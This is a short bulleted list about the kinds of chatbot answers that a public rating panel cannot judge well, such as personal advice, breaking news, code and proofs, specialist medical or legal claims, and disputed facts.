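
- Personal advice depends on details that a panel may not be allowed to see, and the user may act on it before anyone has rated it.
- Claims about breaking news can change faster than raters can reach a verdict.
- Computer code and mathematical proofs need tests or formal checks, because approval from people who can't follow them adds little.
- Medical and legal claims that require training need qualified reviewers, with the public judging at most whether the answer is clear.
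- Claims on which most people share a misconception need an outside check.
- Well-supported facts that one side refuses to accept will often end without a verdict, so the chatbot should state them with their evidence and not wait for agreement.
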